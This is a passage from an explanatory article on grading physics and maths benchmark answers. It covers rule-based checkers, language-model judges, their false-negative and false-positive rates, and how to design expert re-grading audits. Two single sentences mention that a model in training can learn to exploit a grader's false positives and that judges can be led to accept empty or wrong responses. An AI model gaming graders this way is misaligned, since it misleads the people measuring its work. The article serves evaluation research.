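If the model answers 2L sin 2ωt, the tree needs one extra node, a 2 beside ω and t. The reference has seven nodes when drawn as above, so r = 1/7 and the score is about 46. (A program that allows only two factors per multiplication would count the nodes differently.)

The penalty for adding or removing a large branch is reduced, because the rest of the answer may still be right. For example, an electric potential might be the sum of terms for an external field, a point charge and a dipole, and a model that leaves out the dipole still has the other two terms right. Adding or removing a whole branch with x nodes therefore counts as 5 + 0.6(x − 5) edits when x is more than 5, so a ten-node branch counts as 8 edits instead of 10.

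According to Qiu and colleagues, 500 problems scored with partial credit distinguish models as well as about 1,500 scored as right or wrong. The score treats every node alike and doesn't check whether a formula has the right physical dimensions. It also does little to protect correct answers, which get just under 60 at most if the program fails to recognise that they equal the reference formula. Ansari and colleagues used accuracy in their audit because partial credit can hide these grading errors.

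The method was built for single formulas, so *CMPhysBench* (2025), a condensed matter physics benchmark, had to extend it to score equations, intervals, lists of values and matrices.

### Why did the rope tension score zero?

In the rope problem the reference was √6P/18 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The subtraction test confirms that the two are equal:

P/(3√6) − √6P/18 = P(18 − 3√6 × √6)/(54√6) = P(18 − 18)/(54√6) = 0.

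Random testing would also have worked. For example, both formulas give 0.9526 at P = 7. The proof doesn't depend on the sign of P, which rules out a mistaken assumption about the variable, and the formula is so short that a timeout while simplifying it is very unlikely.

Ansari and colleagues report an EED score of 0.0 and a reviewer's note that the expressions are "algebraically the same", but they don't explain the score. They print the final answer in typeset notation, without the model's LaTeX or any error message from the program. PHYBench accepts formulas but not equations, so including "T =" in the box might have caused the zero. A stray word or a command that the parser didn't recognise might also have caused it. Nothing published confirms any of these explanations.

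The zero has more than one possible cause. PHYBench gives zero when it can't process an answer, and Qiu and colleagues blame such zeros on the model's formatting. But the program could also have read the answer correctly, failed to simplify it, and given it zero in the tree comparison. SymPy would represent the reference as a tree with six nodes and the unsimplified answer as one with nine, only five of which can match. At least four changes are therefore needed, so r is at least 4/6, above the cut-off of 0.6.

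For each rejected PHYBench question, the audit kept whichever of the model's five attempts had the highest EED score, so a best score of zero means that all five scored zero. This suggests a consistent fault, such as notation that the model used every time, though some of the other attempts may have been wrong. Finding the cause would require running the original text through the program one step at a time, so auditors should save the exact contents of the box, the parsed formula and any error message.

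### The graders of PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and CritPt

PHYBench keeps grading simple by using only questions whose answer is a single formula in the variables the question defines. The model may write the formula in any equivalent form, but it may not leave the result as an equation or give a decimal approximation. Other physics benchmarks allow more kinds of answer, so they need more complicated grading rules.

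| Benchmark | What the answer can be | How the grader compares it |
|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | One formula in a box | Simplifies both formulas and tests whether they are equal |
| PRISM-Physics | Formulas and equations | Substitutes constants and units, then solves both equations at random values |
| UGPhysics | A number, formula, equation, interval, true/false, multiple choice, or a list of these | Uses a different rule for each type; a language model reviews the rejections |
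| CritPt | A number, a SymPy formula or a Python function | Uses custom code, with tolerances and equivalent forms set by experts |

**PRISM-Physics** compares equations, which can be equivalent even when they look quite different. Its program first replaces constants and units with standard forms. It then chooses one variable at random, gives random values to all the others, solves both equations for the chosen variable and compares the solutions. It repeats this several times.

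Solving equations before comparing them can introduce another error. The equations V² = 2gh and V = √(2gh) both describe the diver's speed, but the first also has a negative solution for V. A program that keeps negative solutions would find a mismatch if it happened to solve for V and a match if it happened to solve for h.

The benchmark's creators rewrote the problems to define every variable and specify significant figures, but this didn't prevent false negatives. GPT-5.6-Sol got all four parts of the diving problem right but scored zero. One difference was that the model wrote the diver's acceleration as dV/dt, while the reference answer used d²x/dt². These are equal because V = dx/dt, but a program that treats V and x as unrelated variables won't match them. Ansari and colleagues don't say whether this difference caused the zero score.

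PRISM-Physics also gives credit for intermediate steps. Zhao and colleagues represent each solution as a network that records which formulas depend on which. A model that matches one formula gets credit for that formula and all the earlier ones that lead to it. If a solution is a chain of five formulas and the program recognises only the fourth, the score is 4/5. A false negative on the last formula therefore removes the whole point for the final answer but lowers the step score by only a fifth.

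To test this system, two physics experts scored 70 solutions from one model, with a third expert where they differed substantially. Agreement between the program's and the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), was 0.346. For a language-model judge, it was 0.294. Both figures are low, and the judge was at a disadvantage because it could only give 0 or 1, while the program could give partial credit. The test doesn't show how often the program fails to recognise a correct formula.

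UGPhysics ignores units when it compares numbers. Its program writes both numbers in scientific notation, drops the powers of ten and accepts a difference of up to 1% between the remaining numbers. This lets 55 ms match 0.055 s, because both become 5.5, but it would also accept 55 s, which is a thousand times too long. Conversions that aren't powers of ten, such as hours to minutes, still fail. If the program follows the rule literally, it would also reject 9.99 when the reference is 10.0, because it would compare 9.99 with 1.00.

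For formulas and equations, the program removes all physical constants. This helps when the reference leaves out a constant such as ħ and the model includes it, but it can hide a missing constant that matters. When a question has several answers, the program marks the whole response wrong if there is one mismatch.

Any answer that these rules reject goes to a second stage, where GPT-4o compares it with the reference. GPT-4o is also given the problem description, so it can recognise that hν and E₂ − E₁ are the same energy. This stage can correct false negatives from the first stage but not false positives, because it receives only rejected answers. *UGPhysics* adopted this design partly because of a reported 12% error rate in judging physics answers on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

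**CritPt** relies mostly on the design of its questions and answer format. Each question is supposed to define all symbols, conventions and units. The model's answer is first turned into a structured block of code, which a custom script then scores. If a formula is too complicated for SymPy or has too many equivalent forms, the model has to write a Python function, which the grader runs on test cases. This is much like testing at random points and avoids having to simplify the formula, but a model can get the physics right and still lose the point through a programming mistake.

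According to Zhu and colleagues, the reference solutions to 70 of the 71 challenges are private, to keep them out of models' training data. The evaluation service reports only total scores, so an outside auditor can't see which correct answers it rejected.

### How often do rule-based checkers reject correct answers?

The best measurements come from mathematics. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 answers from four models, two of them trained for long reasoning. GPT-4o provided the ground-truth labels. It was given each question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the two answers were equivalent.

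The close agreement with two human annotators on the general dataset, which includes physics, also held for mathematics. Cohen's kappa was 0.93 over all 1,000 answers they judged, 200 from each of the five datasets. The annotators were volunteers and classmates who followed the same instructions as GPT-4o. They judged only whether an answer matched the reference, so the study can't detect wrong references.

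The table below shows each checker's recall on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the larger of the two reasoning models.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly compares strings) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math (parses LaTeX) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
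| Math-Verify (parses LaTeX) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers, but that figure matches only the Verl row. The average over all three checkers is about 90%. Parsing the LaTeX removes roughly half of the false negatives on mathematics. It also helps on the general dataset, but recall there stays below 60%.

Math-Verify's recall was lower for stronger models, with an average of 0.92 for the two reasoning models and much higher averages for the weaker ones. In one false negative from the study, the reference answer was Cₙ⁴, the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The two are equal, but a checker has to interpret the notation Cₙ⁴ correctly to match them.

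Nearly all the answers that these checkers accept are correct, but they also reject many correct answers. A checker accepts an answer only when it can establish a match with the reference, and wrong answers rarely match by accident. Otherwise it marks the answer wrong, even if the cause was unfamiliar notation, a failed calculation or an unfinished comparison. Science answers tend to need more processing steps than mathematics answers, and each step adds a chance of failure. If parsing, unit conversion and comparison each work for 95% of correct answers and fail independently, all three work for only 86%.

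Strictness makes more sense in training, which is what the checkers in this study were for. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow a model's learning, whereas a model can learn to exploit a false positive, and its training can then collapse. On a benchmark, however, each false negative lowers the model's score, and nothing later corrects it.

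## Language-model graders: why a judge rejects a correct answer

A language-model judge can match ethanoic acid to acetic acid, or 50 cm to 0.5 m, without a hand-written rule. It can also use the question, whereas most rule-based graders compare only the two answers. But judges also reject correct answers, and their mistakes are harder to trace than a parser's because the same judge may accept one equivalent answer and reject a very similar one.

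### What the judge receives

A judge's prompt normally contains the question, the reference answer, the model's response, and instructions for comparing the two answers. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, the judge also extracts the final answer.

*SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete prompt for grading science answers. The judge must compare only the final answers and ignore formatting and any errors in the working. For formulas, it must check the algebra step by step and, if doubt remains, test them with numbers at several points. Numbers need to agree only within rounding. If an answer has several parts, every part must match, though usually in any order. The judge then returns a verdict of correct, incorrect or invalid, with invalid used for refusals and for responses that break off or repeat themselves.

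The prompt also instructs the judge to treat the reference as "definitive and always correct" and the question as always valid, and not to solve the problem itself. These instructions stop the judge from overruling a correct reference because of its own physics errors. But if the reference is wrong, a judge that follows them will reject every correct answer.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their prompt with one adapted from another judge, the accuracy of the general-purpose model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct fell from 88.7% to 75.4% on a set of hard grading cases. The same change raised another model's accuracy from 70.3% to 78.1% on a different set. A judge's recall is only meaningful together with the prompt used to measure it.

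Some prompts leave out the question. Huang and colleagues gave their untrained judges only the two answers, to stop them from overthinking. A judge can match 45° with π/4 from the answers alone, but it needs the question to match hν with E₂ − E₁ in the *UGPhysics* example, because their equality is stated only in the question.

### Equivalent formulas

A judge can reject a formula that is equivalent to the reference answer because it compares only how the two look, or because it tries the algebra and gets it wrong. The verdict is the same in both cases, so an auditor needs the judge's written explanation to tell them apart. Even that explanation may not show how the judge reached its verdict.

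Zheng and colleagues built a test of 2,500 grading cases, 500 each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general question answering. Five language models had disagreed on each case, and human experts supplied the correct verdicts. Half the answers were right, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5 scored 89.0% in biology and 88.0% in chemistry but only 74.6% in physics, the hardest subject for every judge tested. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low physics and mathematics scores to the transformations these subjects require, such as factorising a formula or expanding it as a series.

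The test included answers that language models had rewritten in other forms, and GPT-5 scored below 50% on these in mathematics and physics. Some of the rewrites were probably not equivalent to the original answers. The instructions for producing them allowed approximations, such as x − x³/6 for sin x, and one sample list included "ice bath" as another way to write 80 °C. Human experts had to sort the good rewrites from the bad, so a judge could err by accepting a bad rewrite as well as by rejecting a good one, and the score is therefore not a false-negative rate.

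*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that judges miss correct formulas. Its test set contains 2,817 responses selected from more than 1.3 million by 53 models, mostly cases on which automated judges had disagreed. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 67.2% of the formula answers, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 11.0%. These figures imply that it accepted only about 7 correct formulas. CompassVerifier-32B, a judge trained for grading, accepted about 86. GPT-4o's recall, the share of correct formulas it accepted, was therefore at most about 8%, and most of its right verdicts were rejections of wrong answers.

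That is far below what a judge would achieve on ordinary answers, because the easy cases had been removed. GPT-4o also had to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Zheng and colleagues found that judges of several sizes became more accurate when they reasoned first, which makes sense if the task is to rearrange a formula. But in their tests, models built for long reasoning did no better overall than ordinary chat models.

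A judge needs the question to decide whether to accept an equivalent answer. During the human review, Liu and colleagues recorded more than 30 patterns that cause judges to make mistakes. Under their guidelines, a judge should accept an answer in a different unit if the values agree after conversion, and should accept −5 for a decrease of 5 if the minus sign only shows the direction. But if the question asks for a simplified formula, the judge should reject an equivalent formula that isn't simplified.

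### The polymer force law

The polymer question from *Humanity's Last Exam*, mentioned earlier for its sign convention, combines several of these difficulties. It concerns a chain of n masses joined by rigid, massless links of length ℓ. At a fixed temperature, the chain's ends attract each other with a force proportional to the distance x between them when x is small. The task is to find the force law when the chain is thermally isolated, in terms of x, ℓ, n and E(0), the kinetic energy when x = 0.

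The reference answer is

F = 3E(0)x/(nℓ)².

GPT-5.6-Sol's answer, as Ansari and colleagues report it, was

F(x) = −[3E(0)x/(n²ℓ²)] exp(3x²/(2n²ℓ²)).

The exponential appears because pulling the ends apart does work on the chain. No heat can escape, so the kinetic energy E rises as x grows. At any given energy, the force has size 3Ex/(n²ℓ²), and the energy gained per unit of distance equals this force:

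dE/dx = 3Ex/(n²ℓ²).

The solution is E(x) = E(0) exp(3x²/(2n²ℓ²)). Putting this energy back into the force gives the model's formula, apart from the minus sign.

When x is small, the exponential is close to 1 and the formula nearly matches the reference answer. If the chain's ends are 1% of its full length apart (x = 0.01nℓ), the exponential is 1.00015 and the two forces differ in size by 0.015%. At 10% of the full length, they differ by 1.5%.

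To match the answers, the judge had to take this limit, equate (nℓ)² with n²ℓ², and read the minus sign as indicating direction. The model had already taken the limit and written −3E(0)x/(n²ℓ²) below its main formula, so only the sign differed. The judge still gave the answer zero. Ansari and colleagues don't include the judge's explanation, so the cause could have been the sign, the exponential or the presence of two formulas.

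The question mentions small x only when it describes the chain at a fixed temperature, so a strict reader could argue that the limit doesn't apply to the isolated chain. In that case, the model's full formula is the better answer and the reference is an approximation to it, but the physics in the model's answer is correct on either reading.

A judge or auditor can test whether a longer answer is more general than the reference or just different by applying the conditions in the question and checking whether it then matches the reference. But this test can't detect errors that also disappear in the limit, such as the wrong coefficient in an exponential. A reference that said "size of the force, to first order in x" would have made the comparison much easier.

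The reviewers examined 98 rejected physics answers from *Humanity's Last Exam* and attributed only four of the rejections to errors by the judge.

### Five judges with a correct, false or missing reference

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) measured how the reference affects a judge's marks. The study used 1,151 questions from university textbooks and two British school exams, GCSE (usually taken at 16) and A-level (usually at 18). GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and three people from Durham University marked each one, with the majority deciding the mark.

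Five models then marked the same answers: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Each model marked them when given no solution, when given the correct solution and when given a false one. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 make the false solutions through simple changes to the correct ones, such as reversing a sign or multiplying a number by ten.

The table shows the average error as a share of the marks available. The last column covers only the 652 answers that the human markers gave full marks, so any error there is credit the judges withheld from a correct answer.

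| Solution supplied | Average error, all answers | Average error, fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| False | 31.6% | about 29% to 60%, depending on the judge |

All figures except the range at the bottom right are for the average of the five judges' marks. The correct solution reduced the overall error by about a third, but it didn't reduce the error on correct answers.

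The most extreme disagreements follow the same pattern. Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero. With the correct solution, this happened for only 2 answers. The opposite disagreement, with zeros from all five judges and full marks from the human markers, became slightly more common, rising from 9 cases to 12. A reference solution helps a judge catch a wrong number, but it can also lead the judge to reject a correct answer written in a different form.

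Yeadon and colleagues found three main causes of these unanimous zeros:

- **Estimates.** One question asks roughly how many books fit in a library. The textbook says 600,000, but any answer of about the right size should pass.
- **Rounding.** Another asks how many yards longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The textbook says 9.4, and the judges rejected the more precise 9.361.
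- **Wording.** Some answers explained a physical process correctly but in unexpected terms.

The main marking prompt had no instruction about rounding. The prompt from Zheng and colleagues has one, and a judge that followed it should accept 9.361, so this kind of false negative is easy to prevent.

When given a false solution, all five judges gave no marks to five fully correct answers on questions worth several marks. The averages in the table show much wider damage. The judges could still tell better answers from worse ones to some extent. The rank correlation between their average mark and the human mark (1 would mean the same order) fell only from 0.885 to 0.772. They were also following their instructions to compare each answer strictly with the solution. A benchmark judge is in the same position on the star question, where the reference was wrong.

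Removing the reference would avoid this problem but create others. On a textbook question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool, GPT-3.5 left out atmospheric pressure and gave 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million. All five judges gave it full marks when they had no reference solution. Judges without references can also reject correct answers, particularly on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a judge rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

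The study also included 771 Durham University exam questions, which the judges marked without solutions. Their average error was between 20% and 25% of the available marks. Averaging all five judges gave an error of 21.6%, slightly worse than the best single judge's 20.2%.

These percentages may not carry over to a research-level benchmark. Most of the school and textbook questions were worth only one or two marks, and GPT-3.5 writes much simpler answers than current models. The judges also gave marks without written reasoning. In a pilot test, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason first reduced its errors, but a version of DeepSeek with built-in reasoning showed no comparable improvement.

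### Judges trained for grading

A judge can be a general-purpose model given only a prompt, or a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect verdicts. Huang and colleagues compared both kinds on mathematics, using answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after removing those that Math-Verify had already accepted. In this table, precision is the share of the judge's accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the remaining correct answers that the judge accepts.

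| Judge | Trained for grading? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The numbers look low because Math-Verify had already filtered out the easy correct answers. Only about 17% of the remaining answers were correct, judging by the precision of random guessing. On the full set of answers, general-verifier had an average recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.99. Comparing the recalls in the table with those of rule-based graders would be misleading, because the rule-based graders were measured on all answers.

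Training seems to help, since general-verifier, with only 1.5 billion parameters, beats untrained models several times its size. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the trained judges were given the question. None of the judges in the table had more than 7 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model might do much better.

CompassVerifier is a family of models trained to judge answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Its training data includes reference answers rewritten as equivalent formulas, which a computer algebra program checked. Adding these formulas raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version from 84.0% to 86.7%. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, correctly judged 91.8% of the science cases in the test that Liu and colleagues built, compared with 83.2% for GPT-4o.

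SCI-Verifier is aimed at science. Zheng and colleagues first trained it on short explanations from larger models, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and discourage long answers. The table shows accuracy on their 2,500 hard cases.

| Subject | GPT-5 | CompassVerifier-32B | SCI-Verifier-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.6% | 77.4% | 87.6% |
| Physics | 74.6% | 67.6% | 79.6% |
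| Chemistry | 88.0% | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Biology | 89.0% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| General questions | 90.4% | 82.8% | 89.2% |

SCI-Verifier has an advantage here because its training data came from the same process as the test. On an outside set of hard cases, it scored 90.3% and GPT-5 scored 90.4%. It also did worse than GPT-5 in chemistry, so a judge's average score is a poor guide to its accuracy in a particular subject. Even in physics, where it did better than GPT-5, it gave the wrong verdict on about one hard case in five. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of those mistakes were false negatives.

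### Rules first, then a judge

Judges can recognise many correct answers that rules miss, so a two-stage grader like the one in *UGPhysics* runs the rules first and then lets a judge overturn their rejections.

Suppose the rules have recall R₁ and false-positive rate F₁. Let r be the share of the remaining correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of the remaining wrong ones. The combined grader then has

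R = R₁ + (1 − R₁)r,

F = F₁ + (1 − F₁)f.

Neither figure can go down. The judge can only add acceptances, some of them mistaken.

Huang and colleagues tested the design on four mathematics datasets. The averages were:

| Grader | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B alone | 76.1% | 97.5% |
| Math-Verify, then DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.7% | 98.0% |
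| Math-Verify, then DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 98.8% | 99.1% |

The small DeepSeek model is a poor judge by itself because it rejects nearly a quarter of correct answers, including many simple ones. Running Math-Verify first keeps the model from rejecting those simple answers, and the model then accepts some of the correct answers that Math-Verify misses. With general-verifier as the judge, the false-negative rate falls from 7.1% to 1.2%.

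Recall has more room to improve in science than in mathematics, because Math-Verify alone has a recall of only 0.47 on the general dataset. If a judge accepted 86% of the remaining correct answers, as general-verifier did in mathematics, the combined recall would be 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.86, or about 93%. If it accepted 59%, as the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge did, the combined recall would be about 78%. Both estimates may be too high, since judges recognise equivalent answers less reliably in physics than in most other subjects.

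### The cost of a lenient judge

A prompt can make a judge more lenient, for example with an instruction to accept any answer that might be equivalent. This reduces false negatives but usually lets more wrong answers through.

Suppose the rules accept 75% of correct answers and no wrong ones. A careful judge then accepts 86% of the correct answers the rules rejected and 2% of the wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 95% and 20%.

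| | True accuracy | Rules alone | With the careful judge | With the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80% | 60.0% | 77.6% | 83.0% |
| Weak model | 30% | 22.5% | 30.4% | 43.6% |

The lenient judge makes the strong model look slightly too good and the weak model look much too good, because the weak model has more wrong answers for it to accept. It also hides much of the difference between them. If the grader has the same R and F for both models, the score equation gives

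q₁ − q₂ = (R − F)(p₁ − p₂).

The true gap here is 50 points. It shrinks to 47 with the careful judge, 39 with the lenient one and 37.5 with the rules alone. A false-positive rate of 20% therefore harms model comparisons nearly as much as a false-negative rate of 25%.

Some judges tend to accept wrong answers, and others tend to reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that most lean towards accepting. Liu and colleagues suspect the same, because most of the responses their automated judges disagreed on turned out to be wrong. But GPT-4o rejected nearly all the correct formulas in that test. The survey also cites a model trained to score mathematics answers that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A judge's leniency on one type of answer doesn't predict its leniency on another.

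Some judges can also be led to accept empty or plainly wrong responses.

A better judge can reduce both false negatives and false positives. In the comparison of trained and untrained judges, general-verifier had the highest recall and tied for the highest precision. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much independent evidence as two. With several judges, requiring all of them to accept an answer increases false negatives, while requiring only one to accept it increases false positives.

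An audit of only the rejected answers would make the lenient judge in the example look excellent, because it rejects very few correct answers. Its false positives are all among the answers it accepted, so measuring F also requires an expert to check a sample of accepted answers.

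## Designing a re-grading audit: which answers, which experts, which steps

Expert time is the main resource a re-grading audit uses. A benchmark can produce thousands of answers, and a specialist may have to solve a hard problem before judging a single one. The auditor therefore has to decide first which answers are worth an expert's time.

### Which answers to review

| Answers reviewed | What the audit can find | Main drawback |
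|---|---|---|
| All of them | Every false negative and false positive | Very expensive |
| A random sample | Both kinds of error, in their true proportions | Few examples of whichever kind is rare |
| Only the rejected ones | False negatives | No false positives |
| Only those rejected on every attempt | Persistent false negatives | No false positives or intermittent false negatives |

Reviewing only rejected answers is efficient because every false negative is among them, but it misses every false positive. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Suppose a screening test detects 80 of 100 ill people, and doctors order biopsies only for those who test positive. The biopsies confirm the 80 cases, but nobody looks for the other 20, so the test seems to have detected everyone who is ill. Similarly, if an audit never checks the accepted answers, the grader appears never to accept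 a wrong one.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports reviewers' ratings of both accepted and rejected responses. On MMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice benchmark, the automated grader marked 66.0% of responses correct, while the reviewers marked 37.9% correct. The grader's false-positive rate was 47.4%. Together, these figures imply that about 45% of the accepted responses were wrong and only about 4% of the rejected ones were right. An audit of the rejections alone would have found almost no grading errors. The reviewers rated whole responses, which may explain part of the gap, but in 55 accepted responses the model had chosen an option that the reviewer marked wrong.

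Limiting the audit to questions rejected on every attempt shortens the list further, and Ansari and colleagues did this for two of their six benchmarks. However, the audit then misses most intermittent grading faults. If a grader accepts a model's correct answer half the time, at random, the model loses half its credit on that question, but the chance that all four of its attempts are rejected is only 1 in 16. Benchmark errors will also be overrepresented among the faults found, because a wrong reference answer leads to the same rejection every time.

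Reviewing only some models' rejected answers can also make an audit unfair to the others. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of models on Dutch word puzzles, the researchers first reviewed the rejected answers of only some models, looking among other things for good alternatives to the official answer. They then realised this problem, so they also reviewed every remaining answer that occurred at least six times and rescored all the experiments with the longer answer key. A correct answer that only one unreviewed model gave could still count as wrong.

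A sensible compromise is to sample accepted and rejected answers separately, then weight the results by each group's share of all answers. Suppose a grader accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. Experts review 100 of the 400 rejections and find 40 grader errors, then review 60 of the accepted answers and find none. The raw error rate is 40 out of 160, or 25%, which is too high because rejections make up 100 of the 160 reviewed answers but only 40% of all answers. The weighted rate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 0% = 16%. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) uses this design with language models as the reviewers, drawing 180 answers from each combination of language and label and weighting each group by its true size.

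The auditor should choose the sample before seeing the grader's verdicts or, if that isn't possible, fix the selection rule in advance. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, used a core sample of 105 responses selected before the judge's outputs were available. It reported a "challenge" sample separately, which is right because an error rate among specially chosen cases is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary ones. The core sample covered every model, domain and prompt condition, but even a well-spread sample can contain very few examples of a rare error. On one measure, the judge gave all 105 responses the same label, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 of them but missed the only three inaccurate ones.

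### How many answers to review

If experts review n rejections at random and find that a share s are grader errors, an approximate 95% interval for the true share is

s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n).

With 40 grader errors in 100 rejections, this gives 40% ± 9.6%.

| Rejections reviewed | 95% interval if 40% are grader errors |
|---|---|
| 50 | 26% to 54% |
| 100 | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 35% to 45% |

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many reviews. The formula assumes the sample is a small part of all the rejections. Reviewing 100 out of only 400 rejections narrows the interval to about 32% to 48%, or 127 to 193 false negatives among the 400, and reviewing all 400 removes the sampling error. The formula is also inaccurate near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval is more accurate. For 5 grader errors in 100, the Wilson interval is 2% to 11%, while the simple formula gives 1% to 9%.

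If the experts find no errors, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, even though there may be errors among the answers they didn't check. The rule of three gives a usable upper bound in this case. If a share w of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n is (1 − w)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for w gives about 3/n. If 60 sampled answers contain no errors, the upper bound on w is therefore about 5%, and with 300 it is about 1%.

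The same rule works for reference answers. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports that no reference contradicted its source and puts an upper bound of 0.2% on the contradiction rate, which corresponds to roughly 1,500 checks. But for 12.1% of the references, the source sentence didn't fully determine the answer, so the check was weaker than the bound suggests.

The 5% is a bound on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. F, the false-positive rate in the score equation, is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, and it can be higher than 5%. In the example, up to 30 of the 600 accepted answers could be wrong. If 240 of the 400 rejected answers are also wrong, F could be as high as 30/270, or 11%. Even so, 30 false positives in 1,000 answers would raise the score by only 3 points.

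All of this assumes independent draws. Four attempts at one question tend to fail together, so one accepted answer from each of 60 questions is a better sample than four answers from each of 15. The bound also applies only to the group as a whole. If ten of the 60 answers are about optics, the bound for optics alone is about 26%.

### Finding suspect questions cheaply

A random sample can estimate how common defects are, but finding most of them this way is slow. Several screening methods rank or flag questions so that experts can start with those most likely to be defective.

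Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use only a table of which models got which questions right. This is the research behind the Stanford AI Lab's findings on GSM8K. It assumes that a model's average score sums up its ability, and that a more able model has a better chance on every question. Models that succeed on one question should then tend to succeed on the others. Three statistics test this:

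- **Item-total correlation** compares the results on one question with the models' total scores.
- **Average tetrachoric correlation** compares the question with each of the other questions. It treats every right-or-wrong result as a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale.
- **Item scalability** measures the question's association with the other questions relative to what chance would produce.

A question is suspicious if its item-total correlation, the correlation between models' results on that question and their overall scores, is negative. Suppose four models score 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% on a benchmark. If only the top two get a question right, its item-total correlation is 0.91. If only the bottom two do, it is −0.91, and either the question tests something unusual or the grading is wrong.

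Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious in each. The benchmarks included school mathematics, medicine, AI safety and Thai exams. Up to 84% of the 50 questions checked in a benchmark had real flaws. Tetrachoric correlation and the two other statistics flagged different questions, so no single one found every known defect.

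Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than most new science benchmarks have results for. The method also doesn't work on questions that every model fails, which matters for hard benchmarks. The results on those questions don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate.

Questions that every model failed are still worth checking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 50,000 questions about images, each answered by ten human annotators, and called an official answer disputed if at most three of the ten had given it. Official answers were disputed for 13% of all the questions and 53% of those that every model failed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but the screen took almost no work.

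Agreement among models is a more specific signal. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), on 69 questions all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the official key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts preferred a different option for the other.

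One disputed question was how buying a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. But the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports, so GDP stays the same, as all 12 models answered.

Unanimous disagreement is therefore a strong sign of a wrong key, but many wrong keys don't produce it. An earlier expert review of MMLU had corrected 85 wrong keys in this set of questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those wrong keys. An audit that relied only on this signal would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

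Agreement among 12 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 12 independent judges. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different developers. Agreement is also harder to use for formulas than for multiple choice. A program has to recognise equivalent formulas before it can count how many models gave the same one, and failures to recognise them may be the reason for the audit.

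A language model can also read the benchmark materials directly. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for benchmarks in which an AI agent completes a task by running code. For each task, a model compares the instructions, reference program, grading script and software set-up, and reports any inconsistencies for an expert to check.

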